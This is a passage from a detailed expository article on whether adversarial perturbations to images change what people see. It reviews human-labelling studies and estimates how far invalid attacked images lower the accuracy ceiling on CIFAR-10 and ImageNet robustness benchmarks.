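| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that matched the original label. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. An L2 change of 6 is twelve times the L2 leaderboard's budget. At an L-infinity change of 0.1, people gave the wrong label to nearly two-thirds of the misleading thumbnails, so the human ceiling under a perfect attack would be about 36% or lower at that budget.

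People were still sure of their answers on the misleading digits, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, so most of these images had probably become clear examples of another digit. Confidence fell to about 3 on the misleading thumbnails, from well above 4 on the untouched ones. Many of these thumbnails were probably just hard to read, and since everyone had to pick one of ten labels, some of the 36% must be lucky guesses.

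The last two columns support what Tramèr and colleagues later argued about norms. Two L2 changes of the same length left accuracy at 89% and 57%. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an L2 change of at most about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, slightly less than 6, yet the misleading L-infinity images lowered accuracy more. This may be because the program lowered their SSIM at every step, not only at the start.

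A benchmark attack isn't designed to lower SSIM, and may never produce the changes that would mislead a person. Sharif and colleagues wrote that the usual budgets allow misleading images in principle, that particular attacks may still produce harmless ones, and that fooling people might be impossible at smaller budgets. They didn't test 8/255, but the loss of 12 points on the thumbnails that were supposed to look similar suggests that an attack at 25.5/255 can hurt recognition even when it is designed not to.

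SSIM is not a suitable replacement for the norms. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two film actors in a portrait, the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. Adding random noise to the original portrait gave an SSIM of 0.87, so the picture of a different person scored as more similar. A slightly rotated image of a horse, which anyone would still call a horse, scored only 0.36.

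### Sixty-three milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether attacks computed on ordinary networks affect people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. None of the ten was trained for robustness. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the edges of the picture roughly as the eye does.

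Thirty-eight people sat before a screen in a dim room. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of black-and-white noise that cut short any further processing of the image. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons. A session used only one pair of classes, which was cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The photographs came in four conditions:

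- untouched, apart from a reduced brightness range that all the photographs shared
- attacked at 32/255 so that the networks would see the other class of the pair
- altered by the same pattern turned upside down, which keeps its size and texture but makes it nearly harmless to networks
- taken from some unrelated class, such as an airplane, and attacked at 40/255 towards one of the two available answers

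In the last condition, both buttons were wrong. If the attack had only degraded the picture, people would have chosen the targeted class half the time. They chose it more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for spiders and snakes. The bias was clear in quick answers but not in slow ones.

When one of the answer buttons was correct, the attack caused more errors than the upside-down pattern. Most people took part in more than one session type, which gave 91 combinations of person and class pair. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower on the attacked pictures than on the upside-down controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reanalysed these answers and put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The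 same attack fooled two networks outside the original ten between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the class and the condition.

Mistakes people make after seeing the altered pictures for 63 milliseconds don't make those pictures invalid. People also misread some unaltered photographs at that speed, so by that standard part of the ordinary test set would be invalid too. Elsayed and colleagues also considered the pictures valid, because they judged the changes small enough for a viewer with unlimited time to see the original class. They noted that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would need some source of truth other than human labels. If the correct class is whatever people choose when given unlimited time, an attack that changes their answer also changes the correct class, so their new answer can't be counted as a mistake.

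However, their evidence that the errors disappear when people have more time was weak. They invited readers to look at the printed examples, and they emailed 13 people a survey about a picture of a spider that had often been mistaken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a proper control, in which 50 people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on those with the upside-down pattern.

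That left a difference of 4.6 points, which is within the range for the brief exposures. The average doesn't show whether about one picture in twenty had become a convincing example of the other animal or all of them had become slightly less clear. Either could produce the difference. Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for the second possibility, since the pattern might cover parts of the picture that people need. Either way, the control is a reason not to assume that every picture keeps its label when attacked at 32/255, which is eight times the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

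Elsayed and colleagues also published a photograph, not used in the experiment, of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. After the attack it looked like a dog even on long inspection, and a change of 8/255 was enough to increase the resemblance. The resemblance weakened as they reduced the number of attacked networks from ten to one. Benchmarks usually attack only the classifier they are testing. This is only one picture judged by eye, but it suggests that if that classifier is an ordinary one, the attacks should affect people less than attacks on ten networks.

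### Pairs of pictures with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for effects at smaller budgets. They attacked six ordinary ImageNet networks at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, using 256-by-256-pixel photographs, and showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. A participant might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Each person judged 96 pairs, plus eight with an obvious answer as attention checks.

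Three experiments differed in what they set against each other.

| Pictures in the pair | People | Choices above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| An omelette made more cat-like, and the same omelette with that pattern mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| An omelette made more cat-like, and the same omelette made more truck-like | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

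(The objects in the table stand in for several classes, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all four budgets.) Each design has a weakness that another one avoids. In the first, the attack might have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. In the second, people might have chosen whichever picture looked more distorted. The third rules out both explanations, because the same pair appeared with both questions and people's choices changed with the question. But its questions are close to nonsense, and people may have understood them in different ways.

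The effect grew with the budget but was present even at 2/255, where people in the third experiment chose the expected picture 52% of the time. Across the three experiments, the average person's bias at this budget was about a fifth as large as the spread between people (a standardised effect size of about 0.2). A network that was not used to make the pictures made the expected choice 85.3% of the time. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about this work, one of the researchers showed his audience a pair at 2/255 and counted about 1.5 times as many hands for the picture that the attack had pushed towards "cat" as for the other.

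People would produce a figure of 52% if they noticed a relevant difference in 4% of the pairs and guessed at random on the other 96%. An experiment with nearly 400 participants can establish even a bias this small beyond reasonable doubt, but establishing that a bias exists does not show that it is large.

The type of network attacked also affected people's responses. In a further experiment, 396 people compared images from attacks at 16/255 on a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small local filters, and a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People clearly preferred the self-attention images as examples of the target class, with an effect size of 0.91. The changes in those images followed object edges more closely, and the self-attention network itself relied somewhat more on shape. Both networks were ordinary, and attacks on networks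 trained for robustness affect people far more.

### Why a choice above chance leaves the label alone

Choosing between two omelettes is a different task from naming one. Write $s_c(x)$ for how strongly a picture $x$ resembles class $c$ to a given viewer. With two versions $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same photograph, the answer to "which looks more like a cat?" depends on the sign of

$$s_{\text{cat}}(x_1) - s_{\text{cat}}(x_2),$$

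plus some noise in the viewer's judgement. Both pictures show the same omelette, so nearly everything in them cancels out, and a trace of cat in one of them can tip the choice. The label of $x_1$ depends on another difference,

$$s_{\text{cat}}(x_1) - s_{\text{omelette}}(x_1).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack raises a picture's resemblance to a cat from 0.01 to 0.02 while its resemblance to an omelette stays at 0.95. This viewer will tend to pick the attacked picture as the more cat-like one, but will still call it an omelette every time. Similarly, people shown the airplane in the earlier experiment could press only "dog" or "cat", so pressing "dog" doesn't mean they saw a dog.

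Veerabadran and colleagues tested this directly by asking people to label single attacked pictures. People made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. This result matters more for the validity of benchmarks than the pair experiments do, because the budget was four times the ImageNet one and people were asked to label each picture, which is the relevant task. It applies only to this attack and these photographs, though. The pattern that made a cat look like a shower-curtain print was the same size, so a budget of 16/255 allows invalid images, but the attack on ordinary networks rarely produced them.

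An earlier dispute shows how much forced choices can exaggerate an effect. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) argued that people can often guess how a network will label a picture made to fool it. Most of the pictures were abstract patterns and textures that had no original label. In two of the experiments, people chose among 48 labels, and around 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

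*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data. The average participant had agreed with the network on only about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants had agreed on as many as half. The published method counted someone who matched the network twice in 48 tries as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would also have counted 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing.

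They then varied the wrong answers people could choose from. One picture was an orange curve that a network confidently classified as a volcano. "Volcano" may well be the best guess when the other labels are drawn at random, and with such labels people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time across ten pictures, where chance was 25%. When the other labels also fit the picture, such as "lighter" or "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement on the same ten pictures dropped to 28.5%. A result that depends this much on the wrong answers can't measure what people see, so an experiment on invalid images needs to offer the full list of classes.

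### Noticing a change

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether someone had tampered with photographs of birds. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, and the attacks were made on one of two standard network designs. Each participant judged 50 images, with ten photographs each shown in five versions, one untouched and four attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw examples of an untouched picture next to one altered at 8/255 and another altered at 1/255.

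At 1/255 people nearly always missed the change. They detected it more than half the time from 4/255 on, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. These rates probably overstate people's ability a little, because four-fifths of the images had been altered, so anyone inclined to answer "perturbed" would have been right most of the time. People had also seen what the attack looks like, and they saw the same bird up to five times.

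Redgrave and Czajka concluded that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful. That is reasonable if the attacker has to get past a human operator, but a visible change can leave the label intact, and a failure to notice a change doesn't prove that the label is the same. Almost no one gave the hand-edited digits of Sharif and colleagues their original labels, and people who never saw the originals were confident in their new answers. They might well have thought such a digit was unedited. A failure to notice a change shows that the label is the same only if people can't tell the altered picture from its original with both in front of them.

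The survey could hardly have asked people for labels, because its photographs come from a dataset of 200 bird species and most people could not have named the species even in the unaltered versions.

In the same paper, an undefended ResNet-50 identified the species correctly in 73.7% of the untouched test photographs but in only 0.15% after an attack at 1/255, the change that people nearly always missed. An undefended CIFAR-10 network fell from 91.7% to 6.5% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. Invalid images can explain very little of these drops. So for an ordinary network, at least at these small budgets, a benchmark that treats every changed answer as an error is almost always right. The 18 points at issue on CIFAR-10 concern a classifier that has already learned to withstand such changes, so an attack on it has to find different changes.

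## Photographs changed with the help of robust networks

Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change the label that people give a photograph, but the classifiers on a robustness leaderboard are designed to resist attacks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked both ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones (the "robustified ANNs" of the title) and asked people to label the resulting images. A "wormhole" is a small change to an image that makes people see a quite different kind of object.

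### Nine categories and four guide networks

Few people know all thousand ImageNet classes, so Gaziv and colleagues used nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The dog category alone covers 118 ImageNet classes, one for each breed.

Every attack needs a network to supply the gradient, which Gaziv and colleagues call the guide. Their four guides were all ResNet-50s. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, PGD produced two types of change:

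- An untargeted change raises the guide's loss for the original label, whatever the picture turns into.
- A targeted change lowers the loss for a prescribed label. A photograph of a dog gave eight such pictures, one for each of the other categories.

The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a grey screen, then nine labelled buttons, with no time limit for choosing one. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, the researchers didn't flash noise after the picture. They mixed in plain circles and triangles, used the mistakes on these to estimate how often each person clicked at random, and corrected the results for this.

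A second network of the same type as the guide, trained from a different random start, labelled the same pictures. It is a fairer comparison with people than the guide is, because an attacker can compute the guide's gradient exactly but can't do this for a person.

### Answers at a length of 30

When the guide had been trained at a budget of 3, an untargeted change with an L2 length of 30 led people to abandon the original category in about 90% of their answers. Changes of the same length from the ordinary guide had almost no effect. The second result agrees with Veerabadran and colleagues, who found that people made few labelling errors on pictures from ordinary networks at 16/255. On their 256-by-256 photographs, that budget allows an L2 length of up to 28, so the size of the change can't explain the difference in people's answers. Random changes also do little up to this size. According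 to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, they begin to cause errors at a length of about 30.

The 90% figure doesn't show that people saw other animals. An attack that made every picture unrecognisable would have given much the same result, because people guessing at random among the nine buttons would miss the original category eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time.

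The targeted changes are better evidence. When changes of length 30 were made with the guides trained at 3 and 10, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, whereas guessing would give 11%. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, up to the same length, had no effect. So a large share of the targeted pictures contained something that people took for the target animal.

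The method also worked on photographs from other sources. People chose the target 51% of the time for new pictures of the same nine categories and 55% of the time for miscellaneous photographs from the internet and social media. They chose it 70% of the time when the attack started from pure noise, although Gaziv and colleagues said these images were often unconvincing for some targets. These percentages don't measure the share of invalid images, because people had no "none of these" button and some pictures had answers from only two people.

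Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the errors. If haste had caused them, more time should have made them less common. Even 800 milliseconds is a short look, but these errors seem to depend much less on brief viewing than the ones Elsayed and colleagues produced at 63 milliseconds.

The change needed to reach the same error rate was about twice as large for people as for the second robust network. People are therefore more robust than this kind of network, but by much less than their indifference to ordinary attacks had suggested. Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on how easily people can be misled, because a model closer to human vision might find more effective changes.

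### Why these changes mean something to people

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients that guide PGD as images. For ordinary networks the gradients looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones they traced edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers then let PGD change the photographs far more than training had allowed. With robust networks, the results often looked like another class, while with ordinary networks they were noisy versions of the original.

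A toy problem from the same paper suggests why. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each data point has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all ten thousand has a mean of $0.04y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 towards the other class turns the mean into $-0.04y$ and brings the accuracy below 1%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can lower its accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training leads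 to the classifier that uses the average and adversarial training leads to the one that uses only $x_1$.

The gradients of the two classifiers differ accordingly. If a classifier outputs the sign of $w \cdot x$, then

$$\nabla_x L \propto -y\,w.$$

For the averaging classifier, $w$ has ten thousand tiny equal entries, so the attack changes each of the corresponding features slightly. For the robust classifier, the only nonzero entry belongs to $x_1$, so the attack has to alter the strong feature. In a photograph, the weak features might be faint regularities in texture, and the strong feature might be the outline of an ear.

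The toy problem doesn't guarantee that people use the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues argued that training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, which should make the network more like people. But the overly robust feature Tramèr and colleagues described is a counterexample, since it has little to do with the true class. The answers Gaziv and colleagues collected are therefore needed to show that the features are meaningful to people.

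The guide trained at 3 disrupted people's answers more at a given length than the guides trained at 1 and 10, so more robustness doesn't always help. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found a similar peak on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures. As robustness increased, the networks' gradients became more similar, then less similar, to an estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of real photographs. The paper used a computed measure of visual similarity instead of human judges, so it supports the ranking of the guides only indirectly.

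### Making the right answer easier

If a robust gradient points to features that people use, following it towards the correct label should make a picture easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* with 62 people, who saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% after changes of L2 length 20. When different networks were used to guide the changes, a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of size 3 again worked better than those trained at 1 or 10, and an ordinary ResNet-50 had a negligible effect. A robust transformer, which has a quite different design, worked about as well as the robust ResNet-50.

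Three conventional tools for improving contrast and lighting changed the photographs by average lengths of 26 to 106 without significantly improving accuracy. The robust guide did something more specific than make the photographs clearer. In one photograph of an antelope, it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo in the background, and in another picture it added a rough likeness of a whole extra antelope to the foreground.

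Smaller changes were enough to help people learn. In another experiment, participants had to tell apart four species of moth, which they knew only by made-up names. For the first sixteen training pictures, the program strengthened the features of the correct species with a change of length 8. It halved the length for each of the next five blocks of sixteen and then left the photographs unaltered. On new, unaltered photographs, these participants were right 58% of the time, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% for guessing. Changes of length 8 or less can therefore carry information about a class that people can use, though the experiment didn't test whether such changes can turn one species into another.

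### Neurons and models of the brain

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team used the same method on three macaques. The monkeys had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. On the first day, the team recorded the responses of about ten sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses and used it to design changes to new photographs, each meant to raise the activity of chosen sites without affecting the others. The monkeys saw the changed photographs the next day.

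In four of the experiments, activity moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, where four standard deviations cover roughly a site's whole normal range. The unintended shift was about 40% as large. The network had predicted a larger and more precise effect.

The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers. A strong neural response to a change is therefore not evidence that the label has changed. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment didn't measure what they thought the pictures showed.

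Other studies looked at whether robust training makes such control possible. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prince and colleagues, in work from the same year, found stronger control over neurons with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people and then attacked the fitted models. Changes designed on ordinary networks mostly failed to affect the other models, while those designed on robust networks carried over and altered the pictures in meaningful ways. No one's brain was scanned while they viewed the altered pictures, so these results are predictions about the brain, not measurements.

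There is also evidence that robust networks do not generally resemble primate vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how strongly networks' and macaques' responses to each picture favoured one category over another, and correlated the two. Nine robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench had an average correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly lower than that of ordinary networks. Their correlation with each other was 0.69. Evidently, a network can supply changes to pictures that affect people even if it does not sort pictures as primates do. Reznik and colleagues also found that robust classifiers still disagree with people about many generated pictures.

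### The distance to ImageNet's budgets

A change of length 30 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs but large compared with the changes that benchmarks permit. The last column of the table shows how much each of the 150,528 values in a picture would differ if the change were spread evenly.

| Change to a 224 × 224 photograph | L2 length | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
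| Training budget of the most effective guide | 3 | 2/255 |
| Largest change within the ImageNet budget of 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| Targeted changes first succeed in over 10% of answers | 9 | 6/255 |
| Untargeted changes alter about 90% of answers | 30 | 20/255 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 | 85/255 |

Gaziv and colleagues describe L2 budgets of 3 or less as typical of research on attacks on a demonstration page for their study. Their main result used a budget of 30, which is ten times that and nearly five times the largest L2 length possible under an L-infinity budget of 4/255. This ratio may understate the difference from the L-infinity benchmark. An L2 budget of 30 lets an attacker redraw a patch of about 58 by 58 pixels by shifting each of its values by 0.3, which even an L-infinity budget of 20/255, five times the benchmark's, does not allow. Talbot and colleagues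 found that their changes tended to gather on the main subject of the picture.

At an L2 budget of 30, the human ceiling on these pictures would be about 10%. There is much less evidence for the usual budgets. Gaziv and colleagues plotted the effect of small untargeted changes without printing the numbers, but they reported that a targeted change had to reach a length of 9 with the guide trained at 3, or 11 with the guide trained at 10, before more than 10% of answers matched the target. (Their scores for two weaker methods, 47 and 196, lie outside the range of 0 to 30 in which they say they searched, but if read as plain lengths, they fit the finding that blending had no effect up to 30.) At a length of 6.1, fewer than 10% of answers would therefore match the target. Untargeted changes must have a larger effect, because any wrong category counts. At a length of 30, the figure was 60% for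 targeted changes and 90% for untargeted ones.

The comparison with the second network gives another rough estimate. If people need twice the change that the network needs, their error rate at 6.1 should be close to the network's at about 3. The network learned to resist attacks of that size, so most answers should stay the same, but robust networks still make some errors on attacks no larger than those they trained on.

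Reznik and colleagues list four strong ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%. The best of them gets 79.7% of untouched photographs right, so the attack lowers its accuracy by about 17 points. If even one attacked photograph in twenty had really changed category, that could account for nearly a third of this loss. The experiments with robust guides neither establish nor rule out such a share.

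Two differences between the experiment and the benchmark affect the estimate in opposite directions. RobustBench's networks for the 4/255 budget were trained against L-infinity attacks, and Gaziv and colleagues found that guides trained this way shifted people's answers much less than L2-trained ones. Attacks on the leaderboard's classifiers may therefore do less to change what people see. However, the benchmark has a thousand classes rather than nine. An attack that turns one breed of terrier into another makes the ImageNet label wrong, but a participant in the experiment would still answer "dog". Turning an image into such a similar class may require a perturbation much shorter than length 30, and most people couldn't judge whether the class had changed.

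A direct measurement would require people to label photographs attacked at 4/255, and some of those people would need expert knowledge of the classes. Researchers have since collected such labels for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes anyone can name, at the standard budget of 8/255.

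## People judge the images that defeated a record CIFAR-10 classifier

These labels come from a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. It had a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 73.71%, almost three points above the previous record. (The leaderboard's best figure has since risen to 75.28%.)

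CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the network got 2,629 of them wrong under attack. It had mislabelled 632 of these before the attack, so the attack caused the other 1,997 errors and lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. AutoAttack normally skips images that a classifier already gets wrong, so the people who judged the 2,629 pictures may have seen those 632 unaltered.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why a scaling curve they had fitted to their training runs levelled off well below 100% accuracy. Gaziv and colleagues had shown that attacks on robust networks can change what people see, so one possible explanation was that some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels.

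### Three colleagues and GPT-4

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 pictures in batches of 100, working at home or in the office over several days. A web page showed the attacked version of each picture first. The participant picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with no "none of these" option, and rated the guess as low or higher confidence, then repeated both steps for the clean version. Participants knew that an attack had taken place because the page's heading was an instruction to guess the perturbed image. The page also kept a running score of how often their answers were right and how often they matched the network's.

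OpenAI's GPT-4 was a fourth participant and labelled only the attacked versions. It chose from the same ten classes, gave the same kind of confidence rating, and labelled 1,160 pictures correctly, or 44.12%. A prompt that mentioned possible attacks improved its accuracy by about 5% in a trial on some of the pictures. The team kept a simpler prompt, partly because the human participants had not received such detailed advice.

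Bartoldson and colleagues gave their three participants only brief instructions, for example that SUVs count as automobiles and that pickup trucks are neither automobiles nor trucks. An earlier study of how well people label ImageNet had trained its participants extensively, but Bartoldson and colleagues argued that training matters less with ten distinct classes that all three participants already knew.

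### How 1,675 right answers become 90.46%

On average, a person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly, or 64%. Nobody labelled the 7,371 pictures on which the network had withstood the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of these right, which gives

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%.$$

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people misread some of them without any attack, so the remaining 9.54% is not the share that the attack ruined. These 2,629 images are also probably harder than most, since they include every test image that the network mislabelled before the attack.

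People averaged roughly 89% accuracy on the clean versions of these images, about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. At that rate, a person makes about 300 errors on the clean images, compared with 954 on the attacked ones. The attack therefore added about 650 errors per person, or 6.5% of the full test set.

This subtraction is uncertain because the paper describes accuracy on the attacked pictures as "25% lower". If that means a quarter lower instead of 25 points lower, accuracy on the clean pictures was about 85%, so nearly 400 of the 954 errors would have occurred anyway and the attack added about 560. Either way, the attack made all three people less accurate, by at least 21% each. If the 632 pictures that the network mislabelled from the start were unaltered, the whole loss came from the other 1,997. Accuracy on those would have dropped by about 33 points, or 28 if "25% lower"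 means a quarter lower.

### A rule for invalid pictures

An average over people does not say which pictures are invalid. The simplest rule would count a picture as invalid if nobody ever labelled it correctly, but with only ten buttons some guesses are right by luck. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people who doubted their answers were often right all the same, while confident answers were usually right. They therefore counted an attacked picture as valid if it met at least one of two conditions:

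- at least two of the four participants (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label
- at least one person gave the original label with high confidence

By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. GPT-4 alone could not make a picture valid, but GPT-4 and one unsure person together could. Including GPT-4 can therefore only have lowered the number of invalid pictures.

The team then removed the invalid pictures from the test set, leaving 9,273. The network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for an average person rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. These percentages are enough to work out how people did on each group of pictures:

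| Pictures | Number | Right answers per person | Wrong answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, valid | 1,902 | 1,574 | 328 |
| Attacked, invalid | 727 | 101 | 626 |
| Attacked, all | 2,629 | 1,675 | 954 |
| Clean versions of all | 2,629 | about 2,330 | about 300 |

About a third of the errors on attacked pictures were therefore on valid ones, meaning that other participants had recognised the original class, or one person had recognised it confidently.

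The table also shows why the average person scored 90.46% when 92.73% of the test set was valid. Someone who recognised every valid picture and never guessed an invalid one correctly would score 92.73%. The average person lost 3.28 points by misreading valid pictures and gained 1.01 points from right answers on invalid ones. The 90.46% figure estimates how well one person would do on the benchmark, but 92.73% is the better guide to how far changed labels lower the ceiling, because it estimates the share of pictures that still fit their labels.

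The 101 right answers on invalid pictures also give a rough test of the rule. At most one person can have identified an invalid picture correctly, and only with low confidence, so three people with 101 right answers each must have been right about roughly 300 different pictures. If all three had guessed blindly among ten classes, the number would be about 180. If they could tell only that a picture showed an animal and guessed among the six animal classes, it would be about 270. Most of the right answers could therefore be educated guesses, so they don't show that the rule threw out many readable pictures.

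Nobody recognised the other 420 or so invalid pictures, which are about 4% of the test set. A rule that counted only these would miss invalid pictures that someone had guessed correctly by luck. The published rule is still lenient, because one confident person can make a picture valid even if the other two people and GPT-4 disagree. Requiring two of the three people to be right could only have raised the number of invalid pictures above 727.

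### How much of the network's loss is invalid

The attack made the network misclassify 1,997 images that it had classified correctly. At most 727 of them, or 36%, were invalid. The true share may be lower, because some of the 727 invalid images may instead be among the 632 that the network misclassified before the attack, and people may have found those hard to recognize even when clean.

Comparing people's errors on clean and attacked pictures gives a similar estimate. The attack added about 650 errors per person, which is 33% of 1,997, or 28% if accuracy fell by a quarter of its value instead of 25 percentage points. The two estimates are not independent because they come from the same three people. Still, they suggest that changed labels account for roughly a third of the 20 points of accuracy the network lost under attack, or about 6 or 7 points. In most of the remaining cases, people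 could still see the original class and the network was wrong.

Removing the invalid images hardly changes the gap between the network and the average person, which is 16.8 points on the full test set and 17.0 without those images. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that networks are closer to human level than people had thought. That is true if the earlier standard was a perfect score, which was 26 points above the network's, but a gap of 17 points is still large.

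### Deceptive and ambiguous pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues called an invalid picture deceptive if most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. About 284 of the invalid pictures (39%) were deceptive. In the published examples, a cat has turned into a bird, a bird into a deer and a horse into a dog, and each picture has features of the new animal that are absent from the clean photograph. The other 440 or so were ambiguous, meaning they showed no object clearly. One comment after the study was that the attack seemed to blur part of the object into the background.

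Bartoldson and colleagues also showed a horse image altered by the weaker ten-step attack they used in training. It looked like a horse, a dog or something in between. This is a single example, but it suggests that some training images can also be invalid, and the network learns to give them their original labels.

The figure of 39% is a less certain measure of how many pictures clearly show another class. Blind guessing can't explain it, because three people guessing at random among the nine wrong classes would produce two or more matches with the network on only about 3% of pictures. But people and networks are both much more likely to mistake a blurred horse for a dog than for a ship. If each person had a 40% chance of making the same mistake as the network, two or more would match it on 35% of the pictures. The definition also ignores the confidence ratings, so some of the "deceptive"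 pictures may only lean towards the wrong class. The claim that they clearly show it rests on the team's own inspection.

The distinction between ambiguous and deceptive pictures affects scoring because the network gives the same answer as most people on the deceptive ones. Removing only the ambiguous pictures and counting the network's answers on the deceptive ones as correct would give it a score of about 80.1%, slightly above the published 79.49%. The filtered benchmark's score is therefore close to what the network would get if it were graded by what people see, at least for the pictures that people examined.

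### Possible errors in the estimate

Three colleagues are too few to show how much people differ, and these three knew that every attacked picture they saw had fooled the network. Someone who saw a dog might reason that "dog" was probably wrong and choose "horse" instead, making the attack look less effective. Someone who expected unreadable pictures might give up sooner, making it look more effective. The running score could also have taught participants which mistakes to avoid. It is hard to say which influence was strongest.

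The assumption that people would label all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly is probably wrong, since participants in Sharif and colleagues' study mislabelled 7 to 9% of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures. Even a 3% error rate on these pictures would lower the estimate for an average person from 90.46% to about 88.3%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore presented their estimates of average human performance as upper bounds.

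These 7,371 pictures could also include invariance-based examples, which count as successes for the network and which the study had no way to find. The network had got all 727 removed pictures wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. This bias is probably modest. If 5% of the 7,371 were also invalid, removing them would lower the network's filtered score from 79.5% to 78.6%. The effect on the ceiling would be larger, because the share of valid pictures in the whole test set would fall from 92.7% to 89.0%. Human labels for a few hundred attacked versions from this group would have provided an estimate of how many were invalid.

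AutoAttack altered the images to fool this network, and misled people only as a side effect. Bartoldson and colleagues warned in a footnote that their figures do not represent how people would perform against attacks aimed at them. An attacker with a good model of human vision might make more than 727 images invalid within the same perturbation budget. So 92.73% may be too high a ceiling when all permitted changes are considered.

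This also limits the use of the filtered benchmark. An attack on another network produces different images, and a photograph that became unreadable in the first attack may stay clear in the second. Testing a new classifier on the same 9,273 photographs would exclude some whose attacked versions are still valid and include others whose attacked versions are not. A proper filter would need new human labels for each classifier.

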